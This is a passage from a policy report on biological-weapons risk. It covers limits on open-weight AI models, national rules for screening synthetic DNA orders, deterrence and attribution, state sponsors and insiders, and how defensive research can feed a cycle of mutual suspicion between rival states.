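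Limits on open-weight release can delay such a group's access to a better model. A developer might hold back its most capable model, or test how dangerous a modified version could be before releasing the original. The delay gives others time to improve DNA screening and vaccines. However, the limits also deprive honest researchers of a model they could adapt and run themselves, and one country's restraint achieves little if developers elsewhere publish something equivalent.

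Goldsmith therefore wants the United States and China to cooperate on standards. He also recommends that American intelligence agencies watch open-source and dark-web forums for people working together on dangerous biological models. Watching forums would be the closest substitute for the account monitoring that developers lose when they publish a model, but it would miss a group that never discussed its work online.

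Limits on releasing model weights would not affect a state that trains its own models. They might matter to a government with good biologists but no AI industry, since an open-weight model could be the best one it can run in secret.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Screening applies to a physical product, so it can stop an order whether the buyer's advice came from a public chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook. It would hardly affect a state laboratory, which can make its own DNA.

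IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, published in June 2026, calls synthetic DNA the most useful point of control, partly because few companies and countries supply complex genes. It estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen their orders before the risk falls meaningfully. Monrad and colleagues, whose organisation was behind that plan, want more than 80% of suppliers to be screening by 2030. They have already revised their strategy because of advances in AI and laboratory techniques, and say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less reliable.

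On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, the strongest US rules so far. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the standards agency NIST, check their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. The software must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

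The US policy on synthetic DNA does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A novice at home has no federal grant to lose, so the policy leaves out the attacker whom screening is best suited to stop. Some suppliers may screen all their customers anyway. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will encourage this and make it harder for skilled lone actors to obtain dangerous sequences, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). That article is a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do its part.

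Only Congress can close the gap with a law. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced by a Republican and a Democrat in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. NTI wants lawmakers to combine it with a similar House bill and cover every supplier, but is aiming for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Major American DNA companies support a law for the whole market because firms that run the checks now compete with rivals that save money by skipping them.

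The European Union was still working on a proposal in mid-2026. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 lists sensitive technologies and synthetic sequences that would need controls and tracing, according to an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body (EESC, 2026). The committee also wants authorities to license buyers of products of concern, as they do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Health ministers first debated the regulation on 16 June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The European Parliament must also approve it, so it is unlikely to become law by the end of 2026.

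In September 2025, China did not have a complete gene synthesis screening system of its own. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) of Tianjin University wrote in *基因合成筛查的机制及应用* that the country needed to build one as soon as possible. They describe a shared digital platform where regulators, suppliers, equipment makers and users could track risky orders in real time. It is unclear whether Beijing has since made screening compulsory. The Biosecurity Law already forbids individuals from buying or holding listed biological materials and equipment, but the ban is hard to enforce unless sellers check their orders.

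Rules elsewhere are less consistent. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell in the United States. But the November policy currently gives that incentive only to companies that want federally funded customers.

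### When deterrence works

A threat of retaliation works only if the government making it can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. A state attacker has territory, armed forces and leaders who want to stay in power. A lone actor may leave no useful trace or intend to die, and a threat has little effect on such a person.

Identifying an attacker can take a long time, as it did after the Oregon salad bar poisonings and the anthrax letters. A government might also hope to escape blame if an outbreak looked natural. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats attribution, or tracing an attack to its source, as part of deterrence.

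Some non-state attackers fear punishment. The Rajneesh group, for example, stood to lose its city if anyone found out about its attack. Better attribution might have deterred its leaders, but would be much less likely to stop a member of an apocalyptic cult.

### Measures that help against both

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. 王 reports that she also wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparation, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that more than 50 experts who met in Washington in June 2025 also supported several layers of defence, on AI models, in the supply of biological materials, and after an outbreak has begun. Some described early detection as a "no-regret" investment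 because it is useful against many threats.

Detection is difficult in practice. BioWatch, an American system that looks for dangerous microbes in city air, has often mistaken naturally occurring microbes for an attack, which made people trust it less. Vaccines arrive too late for the first victims, and outbreak monitoring would do little against a toxin used in an assassination. Hospitals with spare beds and trained staff can help in more of these cases, but they are expensive to maintain in years when nothing happens.

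These measures might discourage a government from attacking. If its leaders expect the other country to contain an outbreak quickly, they have less reason to risk retaliation. This idea is called deterrence by resilience. A terrorist who wants publicity might attack anyway, but would probably kill fewer people.

### State sponsors and insiders

Some attackers have the resources of a state but the motives of a private group or person. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This works better for mixed cases than labelling attackers state or non-state, because a government can provide whatever a group lacks.

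A state sponsor could give a group training, money or material, which would make chatbot refusals and DNA screening much less useful. Deterrence might still work if the sponsor's leaders thought others could trace the attack to them. They would also have to trust the group with a weapon that might infect their own people. The BWC already bans such help, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to deny it to non-state actors. Other governments would still depend on intelligence, and on export controls that flag unusual purchases, to detect it.

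An insider in a state laboratory already has the skill, the equipment and perhaps the pathogen. AI companies and DNA suppliers would see a customer with a legitimate employer, so protection depends mostly on the laboratory's own staff checks, entry controls and inventories. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), reports that inspectors still compare many of these records by hand, and only during periodic visits. AI could flag discrepancies sooner, such as stock that doesn't match the recorded experiments, though a person would still have to find out why.

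Controls that protect a government from its own employees do not protect anyone from the government. A secret weapons program also increases the danger from insiders, because it gives more people access to dangerous material where no outside inspector can check the security. Ending the program would reduce both risks.

### The cost of guarding against the wrong attacker

A government that plans only for novices might spend its money on chatbot safeguards and DNA screening and neglect intelligence on foreign programs. Those safeguards would also block some of legitimate biologists' questions and delay their DNA orders without hindering a hostile state.

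A government that plans only for a hostile state could leave DNA suppliers unregulated and ignore open-weight models, since a well-equipped state needs neither. It might also blame a rival for a lone actor's attack. That mistake could start a war, whereas suspecting a terrorist of a state's attack would more likely waste time and let the guilty government escape punishment.

Fear of a rival can also lead to defensive research that the rival finds threatening. Suppose a country suspects its rival of developing a new pathogen and secretly makes a sample to test a vaccine. The rival discovers the laboratory but can't tell what the work is for, so it begins similar research. The first country takes this as proof that it was right. Both could end up with the knowledge to make a weapon that neither originally wanted. The United States has already taken a similar first step, by secretly building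 a model of a Soviet germ bomblet.

Allen's *Deterrence of Biotechnological Threats*, a paper from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, is an example of how a warning can feed this cycle. It includes "lone-wolf bio-terrorists" among the threats but is mostly concerned with China's rise in biotechnology. It cites China's interest in "specific ethnic genetic attacks" as a reason for the United States to prepare defences. But the phrase comes from a Chinese military textbook, where it is a warning about dangers to China. A Chinese officer could just as easily read Allen's call for preparation as evidence of American interest in these weapons.

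Governments can reduce this danger by choosing defences that are hard to mistake for weapons work. A rival has little reason to fear hospital preparation or outbreak monitoring, but far more reason to fear a secret project to create and study a new pathogen, even if the scientists only want a vaccine. If a government considers such research essential, it could declare the project, explain why existing pathogens would not be enough, and let foreign scientists examine the results that are safe to share.
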